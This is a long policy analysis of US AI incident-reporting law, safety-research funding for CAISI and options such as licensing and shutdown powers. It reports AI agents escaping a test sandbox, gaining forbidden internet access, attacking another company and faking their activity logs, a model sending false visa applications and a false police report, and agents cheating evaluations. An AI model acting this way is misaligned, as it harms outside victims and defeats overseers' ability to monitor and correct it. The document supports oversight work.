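In October 2023 NAIAC proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team, led by the Commerce Department with support from departments such as Defense or Energy. The team would catalogue incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and recommend fixes. NAIAC wanted to house it in a federally funded research centre, which could work with companies' confidential information as well as classified material on weapons.

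The precedent was the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Gailmard, Spence and colleagues in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, the Pentagon's research agency helped create it after the Morris worm of 1988, the first large-scale attack to severely disrupt the internet. NAIAC noted that using an existing research centre let the team start basic work within several months.

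The proposal would not have required companies to tell the team anything, which was an obvious flaw. Its scope was also very wide, from deepfake videos to the stability of financial markets.

In November the committee addressed part of this gap by recommending a pilot system for reporting adverse events. In medicine, an adverse event is harm that follows the use of a drug or device, whether or not anyone has proved that the product caused it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list NAIAC among those who want to copy the voluntary systems of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A pilot was a modest request, and it was reasonable because there was no agreed definition of an AI incident.

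Neither proposal led to a working federal system. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for more capacity to respond to AI incidents and for a centre to share information about AI security threats. Gailmard and colleagues considered this a good first step that fell short of adverse event reporting. One of them, Daniel Ho, served on NAIAC, so their support for the idea isn't entirely independent of the committee's.

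### What reporting has achieved in other industries

Part of the argument from medicine is that trials can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Regulators therefore need to hear from doctors and manufacturers after the drug goes on sale. In 1937 more than 100 people in the US died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. It did not require them to report adverse reactions to the FDA until 1962.

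Aviation has the most admired voluntary reporting system. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. It removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them to punish anyone, so a pilot who admits to a near miss has little to lose.

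The railways copied this arrangement, with NASA again receiving the reports, and it largely failed. Wei and Heim found that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may be more like the railways than the airlines, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their staff also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the other aviation schemes.

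Compulsory reporting can change behaviour as well as supply information. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of state laws that make companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The same study shows how much definitions matter. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts in which the hacker had also taken the key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

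Vague reporting rules are easier for companies to evade. When unclear rules required American carmakers to hand over documents on safety defects, they denied that faults in their cars were defects or had anything to do with safety. One carmaker later recalled its cars for a fault it had denied was a safety defect.

These examples suggest using both mandatory and voluntary reporting. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. But near misses greatly outnumber disasters, and a company is more likely to describe a near miss candidly if it won't be punished. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a short list of severe events that developers must report and a voluntary channel for everything else.

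### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

The federal government briefly required AI companies to report on the development of their models, but not on incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents impose certain economic controls, such as making companies put defence contracts first. Reporting began in January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024).

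The rule applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, a model with more than 10^26 operations of training computation. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10^23. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from hackers and spies
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and how they secured them
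- the results of red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons and hacking

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation, although the rule only required companies to provide information and gave officials no power to stop a release. Axios reported that Commerce declined to name the companies the rule covered. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring reports every quarter, but it had not finalized that rule when Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed any decision.

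The rule was in one way better designed than much of what followed, because the reporting duty began with training rather than release. It would probably have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model, if the model's training passed the threshold. Commerce would then have learned that the model existed and how it had done in tests, but not that it had attacked anyone.

### California and New York

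California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in its final form in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. The largest developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

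| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Who has the additional duties | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same |
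| Who receives the usual reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's 24-hour warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains. Both states also let members of the public report incidents. Oddly, both apply the incident duty to every developer above the compute threshold but reserve the fines for those above the revenue threshold. A small company with a dangerous model would break the law by not reporting an incident, but would not face these fines.

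New York is still setting up its system. It opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits.

California recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
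- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The last category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's law has a nearly identical clause. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives much the same definition of catastrophic risk.

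These conditions are hard to meet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted a similar problem. The law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, may show how many reports it has received.

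### What Washington has done since the summer

At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force promised a system of "early warnings and systemized notifications" from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. By December the White House had not published a protocol.

The administration has been inconsistent about what happens to companies that don't report. Anthropic disclosed in the autumn that its model Claude had submitted fictitious visa applications to the State Department and sent a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police. The Force responded that notifying the government was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate late reports. But RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* pointed out that the Force named no penalty.

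On 12 November, Force officials asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg. They thought the old grounds for punishing companies might be out of date and might discourage them from sharing information. This created a conflict, because the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair helps lead the Force, had begun preparing possible legal action over AI safety a few weeks earlier. Aviation avoided this problem by having NASA receive the reports.

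The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives some legal protection to companies that monitor their networks for attacks and share what they learn, which might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance laws. CNA reported in November that the act was due to expire in December. Renewing it would help a bank warn others about an AI-powered attack. It would do much less for a developer whose model had deceived its monitors without attacking anyone, because the act is about cyber threats.

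Congress has broader proposals. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Commerce would choose which models to cover, and their developers would have seven days to report:

- attempts by a model to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
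- theft of model weights, and attempts at it that had a credible chance of success
- abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
- evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious consequences
- serious near misses that luck prevented, and not the developer's safeguards

Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a violation.

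The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced in July, has a shorter list and a 72-hour deadline. It would make developers report any loss of control of a frontier model, without California's condition that someone be hurt. It would also require a public report before release. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and LegiScan shows that Moran's bill has no other sponsor and has not moved since its referral. Unless the current Congress passes them, both bills will expire when it ends in January 2027, so a committee advising on them now is in effect advising on the bills that replace them.

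### Who would have heard about the Hugging Face attack?

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found a connection between its agents and the attack. The table counts each reporting deadline from that date and includes the two federal bills as if they had been law.

| Rule | Position in July 2026 | Would the attack count? | Who would hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | No, it had no incident rule | No one | None |
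| SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August, had it counted |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Perhaps, as deception | DIGIT | 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Probably | Commerce, then congressional leaders | 27 July for Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Probably, as loss of control | Commerce | 23 July |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. I think this is too simple, because the exclusion covers tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and some of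 its agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The greater obstacle to requiring a report is that the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and all the disguises that METR saw were small.

Moran's bill also has an exclusion for tests, but OpenAI would have struggled to use it. The exclusion applies only if the test was designed to bring out the behaviour in question, the model was not in commercial use, and the behaviour gave no sign of what the model might do in commercial use. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack targets inside the test, but it never asked them to attack another company, and one of the models involved was a commercial product.

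A shorter deadline would have changed little. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, and a spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The delay came earlier, in the time OpenAI took to understand the first warnings.

An earlier reporting trigger could have made a difference. In late May an OpenAI team noticed that agents were using a message board and had internet access they were not allowed to have. Moran's bill would have made such unauthorised access reportable in itself, so Commerce could have received a report by early June, about five weeks before the break-in. Even if an official had just filed the report away, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the team had seen, and the people running the response in early July might then have known about the message board.

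OpenAI took a similar view of early warning in August, when it asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would be a useful addition, since a company can't report what it doesn't notice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, also concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

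The reporting sections of SB 53 and the two federal bills require developers to inform officials, but not the company that their model has attacked, so they would not have helped Hugging Face directly. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, but a smaller company might never have noticed it.

### Over-reporting, lawsuits and leaks

Businesses often object that a broad duty would bury officials in trivial reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) raised this objection to New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies and asked for a materiality threshold, so that only significant events would count. The concern is reasonable. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Moran's bill could require a report each time an AI agent tries to get around restrictions, which happens far more often than agents breaking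 into companies. The bill's section on dangerous abilities might also cover nearly every new frontier model.

Compulsory reporting should cover as narrow a category as possible, defined by what a model did. An agent that reaches an outside network without permission would clearly qualify. If an agent only writes about wanting to do so, its developer could include the incident in a quarterly count. Companies should also be able to send a short first notice and add the details later. Requiring them to understand an incident fully before reporting it would delay reports, and requiring them to name a cause within 72 hours would often produce wrong guesses.

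Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Moran's bill would keep reports out of lawsuits and prosecutions. This is fair because the developer would still be liable for the underlying conduct if someone proved it by other means. The victim of a break-in, for example, could still sue. But the bill would also stop any government from using the information to regulate the company that supplied it. Officials could use a report to deal with an immediate danger, but they couldn't use it to impose a new safety rule on the developer, even if the developer had reported the same failure five times. A committee should support keeping reports out of court and oppose the limit on regulation.

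The administration's 12-month limit on liability would work better if it applied only to companies that reported incidents on time. A company that hid an incident would then be worse off than one that admitted it.

Reports could also reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that nobody has fixed. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would limit access to officials with a specific need to know. Both provide for annual summaries that combine incidents and remove names. These precautions are sensible, but there are so few frontier developers that the public may learn almost nothing from a summary vague enough to protect them. For the most serious incidents, the government could publish a separate account once the developer has fixed the weakness. The independent investigation board that CSET proposes would suit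 this job because it could explain the cause without also having to decide on a punishment.

Several overlapping laws could also make a company file the same report three or four times. Under the section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, California can accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, and Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York. Congress could therefore end the duplication without abolishing the state laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would displace them. That would be risky if a court later struck down the federal replacement.

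A committee could put most of this into one recommendation to Congress. Developers of frontier models would have 72 hours to notify CAISSI when a model enters an outside system without permission, when someone steals its weights, or when it contributes to death, serious injury or major damage. The duty would cover training, testing and internal use, and developers would have to warn any outside victim immediately. They would also have to tell CAISSI about each new model before using it widely inside the company. CAISSI is a good recipient because it doesn't regulate the companies, so the Attorney General should seek any fines for failing to report.

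The President could start sooner by putting the same terms into federal AI contracts. Wei and Heim note that White House guidance from 2024 required government contractors to report serious AI incidents. Contract terms would miss companies that sell little to the government, but they would give officials some experience with such reports before Congress wrote a permanent rule.

### Protecting staff who report concerns

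Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has failed to report something. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to silence "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

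This protection is valuable but narrow. An engineer who maintained OpenAI's servers and found the agents' message board in May might not have been a covered employee. A member of the safety team would have been covered, but might have had trouble showing a catastrophic danger, because the state later decided that even the attack didn't have to be reported. California's general whistleblower law might have helped either of them, since breaking into another company's computers is a crime, but few people would want to risk their career on that argument.

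The federal bills offer employees less protection, and Moran's offers none. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it omits the whistleblower section of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that section the draft's best-thought-out provision. It covered the whole industry, and employees could not sign away their rights. Without it, an employee could be fired for using the new federal channel.

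Companies can fairly object that a mistaken or resentful employee might expose trade secrets or details of an attack. Congress could address this by protecting disclosures to CAISI, inspectors general and congressional committees, which can keep secrets, but not leaks to the press. The protection should cover contractors as well as employees, and should apply if the person had reasonable grounds for concern, even if they turned out to be wrong.

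Some protection for whistleblowers at AI companies may not need a new law. Federal law already protects employees of government contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or law enforcement about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several frontier developers have federal contracts. A committee could ask the administration to state publicly that dangerous behaviour by an AI model counts as such a danger, and to require those developers to tell all their staff.

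## What safety research should federal money pay for?

A test score or an incident report is useful only if someone in government can judge how alarming it is, and researchers are still working out how to make that judgment. NAIAC asked for federal money for this work in 2023 and 2024 but never said how much. Safety made up about 2% of the world's AI research in 2024.

### Why should taxpayers pay?

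Companies tend to underinvest in research that also helps their rivals. Suppose a better way of testing AI agents would cost $5 million to develop and be worth $2 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $10 million, but no company would spend $5 million to gain $2 million. They could split the cost, but each has a reason to let the others pay. A company that did the work alone might also keep the results to itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about frontier models secret.

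Officials also need experts who don't work for the companies. According to IFP, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. After their release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to Mythos. A well-staffed testing centre could have told other agencies what to expect, though research money wouldn't have solved the access problem.

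The main argument against public funding is that the companies already have the models, the computing power and the staff. University researchers often have to work with smaller or older models, which may not behave like the newest ones. The government also pays less. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000 for new AI scientists. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that people who can test models could easily earn more elsewhere. His answer was to recruit them for "tours of duty", in which they work for the government for a while and then leave.

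This is a strong argument against the government building its own frontier model or competing with Anthropic to invent training methods, but a much weaker one against paying people to check the companies' work. Testing a model costs far less than training one, and a company can't independently confirm its own results. Federal money should therefore go mainly to work that companies can't do credibly, or that no single company would pay for because the benefits are spread so widely.

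### The committee's call for "hard funding"

In December 2023 NAIAC advised that the new AI Safety Institute needed "hard funding" for full-time researchers, computing and support staff. NAIAC didn't define the phrase, but presumably meant money in the institute's own budget rather than volunteer help. The institute was then assembling a consortium of volunteers from companies, universities and civil society groups. NAIAC valued the consortium's work but thought volunteers should not be the only people leading sensitive or critical projects. That was sensible, since many volunteers would come from companies whose products the institute was going to test.

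The committee gave several comparisons but did not say how much money the institute should get. Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its own institute. In the United States, the National Center for Atmospheric Research had about $100 million a year, and federally funded research centres often had more. The comparison is rough because the British figure was not an annual budget. The committee evidently had something near $100 million in mind, and its advice would have been more useful to officials if it had asked for that amount.

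NAIAC also mentioned the National Institutes of Health, which spent 83% of its budget on outside grants and 11% on its own researchers. This is a poor model for CAISSI. A medical agency can leave most experiments to universities, but CAISSI has to do most of its testing itself because few universities can get an unreleased frontier model or handle classified information about weapons.

Funding also can't keep a team together if its members are easy to dismiss. In February 2025 the press reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees, mainly people still on probation. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, noted that most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new.

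### What Congress provides

Congress gave the testing centre up to $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. This was a small part of NIST's money for AI research and measurement, which totalled $55 million according to a letter from House members posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The centre also had a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brought its funds for 2026 to about $15 million.

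Comparisons with Britain differ depending on whether they count the loan. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI gets about one-eighth as much money as its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer, which counted the loan, found that AISI had almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Federal spending is only about four times British government spending, so the United States would have to spend roughly $350 million a year to match Britain's share. IFP's estimate of $850 million looks too high.

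Britain's spending on AISI seems to produce results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. The American testers may have found some too, since their agreements with companies allow them to share results confidentially. Transformer also reports that the American centre appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted it, with little effect on the decision. More funding alone wouldn't ensure that officials use the centre's findings.

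Several larger budgets are under discussion:

| Source of the figure | Amount a year | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| House bill to put the centre into law | $20 million | Approved in committee in June |
| IFP's "limited" centre | $26 million | Estimate |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Congress has not decided |
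| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | Estimate |
| Jay Obernolte's amendment to the House bill | $100 million | Withdrawn |

Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called his own $20 million figure "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment after acknowledging that nobody knew exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. The bill would authorize less for the centre than the President has requested.

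The 2027 request would raise the centre's budget but shrink NIST, the agency that houses it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows funding for the laboratory programmes falling from $844 million to $729 million, excluding projects that members of Congress add for particular places. NIST's biotechnology work would lose about a third of its funding, which seems unwise when the government also wants better tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons. The House version would give the laboratories $725 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

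The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November, six weeks into the 2027 fiscal year. The two chambers still had to agree on overall spending, and the White House was already sending Congress its requests for another stopgap bill, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Stopgap bills normally continue the previous year's funding, so CAISSI will probably stay at about $10 million until Congress passes full-year funding.

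PCAST is in a good position to ask for more funding for the centre. Kratsios, its co-chair, has told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". The idea also has support outside the usual safety groups. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls on Congress to increase the centre's funding and protect its work from changes of government.

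### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the largest federal funder of university research in computer science. In 2023 it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a safety research programme of about $20 million with the charity Open Philanthropy. For 2027 the administration requested $655.2 million for AI at NSF, less than in 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the charter for a July hearing. The charter gives no separate figure for safety research.

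The wider request would cut NSF's total budget by 54.7%, and the agency expects it could then fund only 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. Safety researchers would compete with everyone else for those few grants. In April Trump also dismissed all 22 members of the board that governs NSF, and their seats were still empty in July.

Congress may well refuse the cut. It gave NSF $8.8 billion for 2026 after the administration asked for a 57% reduction (FedScoop, *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*). Money for AI is also available when the purpose is popular. At the July hearing, the administration pledged $5 billion to promote AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). But using AI for science, such as discovering new materials, does little to show whether AI agents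 are safe.

University researchers need computing power as well as grants. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives them access to computers, data and software. In June the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make it permanent. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, said he worried that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies.

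### Which research has the best case for public money?

*Measuring agents over whole tasks.* Testers need better ways to check every step an agent takes, and CAISI has started work on them. NIST (2026) describes a simulated office system, with thousands of realistic files, that staff built to study how attackers take control of agents by hiding instructions in what the agents read. Staff also built a program that keeps improving its attacks, and found that ordinary security tests often overstate how safe models are against an attacker who adapts. They have also published work on how agents cheat in evaluations.

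This research takes a lot of labour. IFP notes that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. Every company and government tester could use a better method, so this is perhaps the clearest case for public money.

*Repeating companies' results.* Outsiders have rarely been able to rerun companies' tests of research automation and safer behaviour. CAISI is better placed to do so because its agreements let it attack some models in ways that the normal terms of service forbid. It could run a company's test on the same version of the model, then change the wording or the tools and see whether the result holds. Some failures to reproduce a result would not mean the original was wrong, since small differences in set-up can matter a great deal. Publishing the set-up would help others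 identify those cases.

Federal money should pay for research into which safety methods generalise, meaning that they still work in situations unlike those researchers used to develop them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. A single score can therefore mislead, even if a company reports it honestly. A federal tester could keep a set of tests that no developer has seen. Companies can keep secret tests internally, but their customers have to trust that nobody trained models on them.

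*Studying effects on users.* The committee was right in 2024 that evaluators spent too little effort on how people use AI. AI companies hold the conversation records, but universities are better placed to follow users over months and compare them with people who don't use AI. NIST already has a small programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, to help organisations evaluate such effects. NSF should pay for most of this research rather than CAISI, whose few specialists in cyberattacks and weapons would add little to it.

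*Building secure places for sensitive tests.* Agents escaped from OpenAI's test and caused problems in AISI's, which showed that an ordinary isolated computer may not be secure enough. Tests of weapons knowledge also need rooms, networks and staff that can handle classified material. CAISSI leads a testing group that includes the Energy Department, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, so it wouldn't have to supply all the expertise. The Energy Department is a plausible host because it has national security facilities and supercomputers. The cost could easily exceed CAISSI's budget, so a committee should ask for a design and a cost estimate before it recommends construction.

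### How much of the research can AI do?

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study in which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models that anyone can download. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

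This depended on the failures being measurable. An agent can try many methods if a score shows which ones work, and each extra attempt uses computing time but hardly any staff time. There is less evidence that models can choose what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November.

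This suggests that the federal government should spend more on computing than was sensible two years ago, while still paying people to design the tests and check the results. IFP allots about 7% of its total to computing, which looks low if agents will run many of the experiments. But agents that search for a high score will sometimes cheat, so more automation also means more transcripts to inspect and more need for secret tests.

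The study used small models, which is encouraging for universities because they can afford to run them, but it did not establish whether the same methods would work on a frontier model. The companies have far more computing power for inventing methods, so the government should concentrate on measuring whether those methods work, especially on models too new or too sensitive for universities to obtain.

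### Turning "substantial" into a budget line

NIST's request for 2027 is a more useful model than NAIAC's call for "substantial" funding. NIST wants an extra $16.053 million and 34 new posts for the centre. It expects a quarter of the posts to be vacant over the year because of the time hiring takes, so the money would pay for the equivalent of 25 full-time people. Salaries and benefits come to about $5.1 million, and most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and services. In return, the centre would publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four, rising to 12 by 2029 instead of five.

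The request fails to list a separate amount for computing, and its target for the number of reports rewards the centre for producing many short ones. The target is also hard to reconcile with the administration's reported decision in June to pause publication.

A committee could improve on it with a recommendation like this:

The President should request $60 million for CAISSI in fiscal year 2028, enough for 100 full-time staff. By 30 September 2028, CAISSI should publish one set of tests that score every step of an agent's work, and keep a second set secret. It should also publish its attempts to repeat at least five safety results that frontier companies have reported, including failed attempts.

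| Item | Amount | How the figure was reached |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $35 million | 100 people at $350,000 each, IFP's estimate for a technical employee with benefits and overheads |
| Computing | $15 million | A quarter of the total, to let agents run many experiments |
| Outside researchers | $10 million | Five replication projects at an average of $2 million |

At an illustrative $3 an hour per AI chip, $15 million would rent about 570 chips around the clock for a year. That is tiny for a frontier company but should be enough for a lot of testing. The shares for computing and outside research are judgements, and CAISSI should be free to move money between them as prices and models change. CAISSI would probably also need special pay rates for its most senior people, since IFP's estimate starts from a salary of $195,200.

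The total is six times the 2026 appropriation but still below Britain's budget. It is less than 0.1% of the $81.1 billion bill that would contain it, based on the 2027 version in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. User studies would need separate money. If NSF reserved 5% of its requested AI funds for these studies, that would provide about $33 million, leaving less for other AI research.

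A committee should also specify what CAISSI should do if Congress provides less money. With $27 million, CAISSI could employ 50 people for $17.5 million, spend $6 million on computing and have $3.5 million left for outside researchers. It should keep the agent tests but try to repeat two company results instead of five, choosing the ones officials rely on most when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

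## Should a committee recommend licensing, shutdown powers or a slower pace?

An official who learns from a test or an incident report that a model is dangerous has few clear legal ways to stop its developer. Several groups have proposed stronger powers, which this table lists roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Option | How it works | What triggers it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards for model weights | Developers must protect weights to a set level | A plan to train or keep a frontier model | Delay and less convenient research |
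| Licence above a compute threshold | Training without permission is illegal | The amount of computation planned | Useful models are delayed along with dangerous ones |
| Emergency shutdown order | An official orders a developer to stop running a model | Evidence of an imminent catastrophe | Customers lose a service without warning |
| Limits on AI that builds its successor | A cap on computing for automated research, or a waiting period | A much more capable model, or a finding of unacceptable risk | Slower progress |
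| Coordinated slowdown | Several companies or countries agree to go slower | An agreement | Later benefits, and an advantage for anyone who cheats |

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, responded with 23 recommendations. Most are preparations, such as more money for CAISSI and better defences against disease, and none would make a company get a licence to train a model. They argue that any early measure should:

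- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be small
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

These are sensible tests for a government that doesn't yet know how large the danger is. But mild measures pass them more easily, because any power strong enough to stop a dangerous project would cause large losses if the project turned out to be safe.

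### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and neither the company nor the government can switch that copy off. A shutdown order or a slowdown is therefore much less useful if the weights are easy to steal.

Fist and colleagues want the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres to agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for stricter AI rules, suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress could go further and make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. He considers it entirely possible, though not certain, that China is already stealing American weights.

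Anthropic's experience gives some idea of what slowing down involves. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and now requires its most sensitive models to run on tightly restricted computing clusters. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Many were presumably minor, but even a company with a reputation for caution seems to have had a lot to fix.

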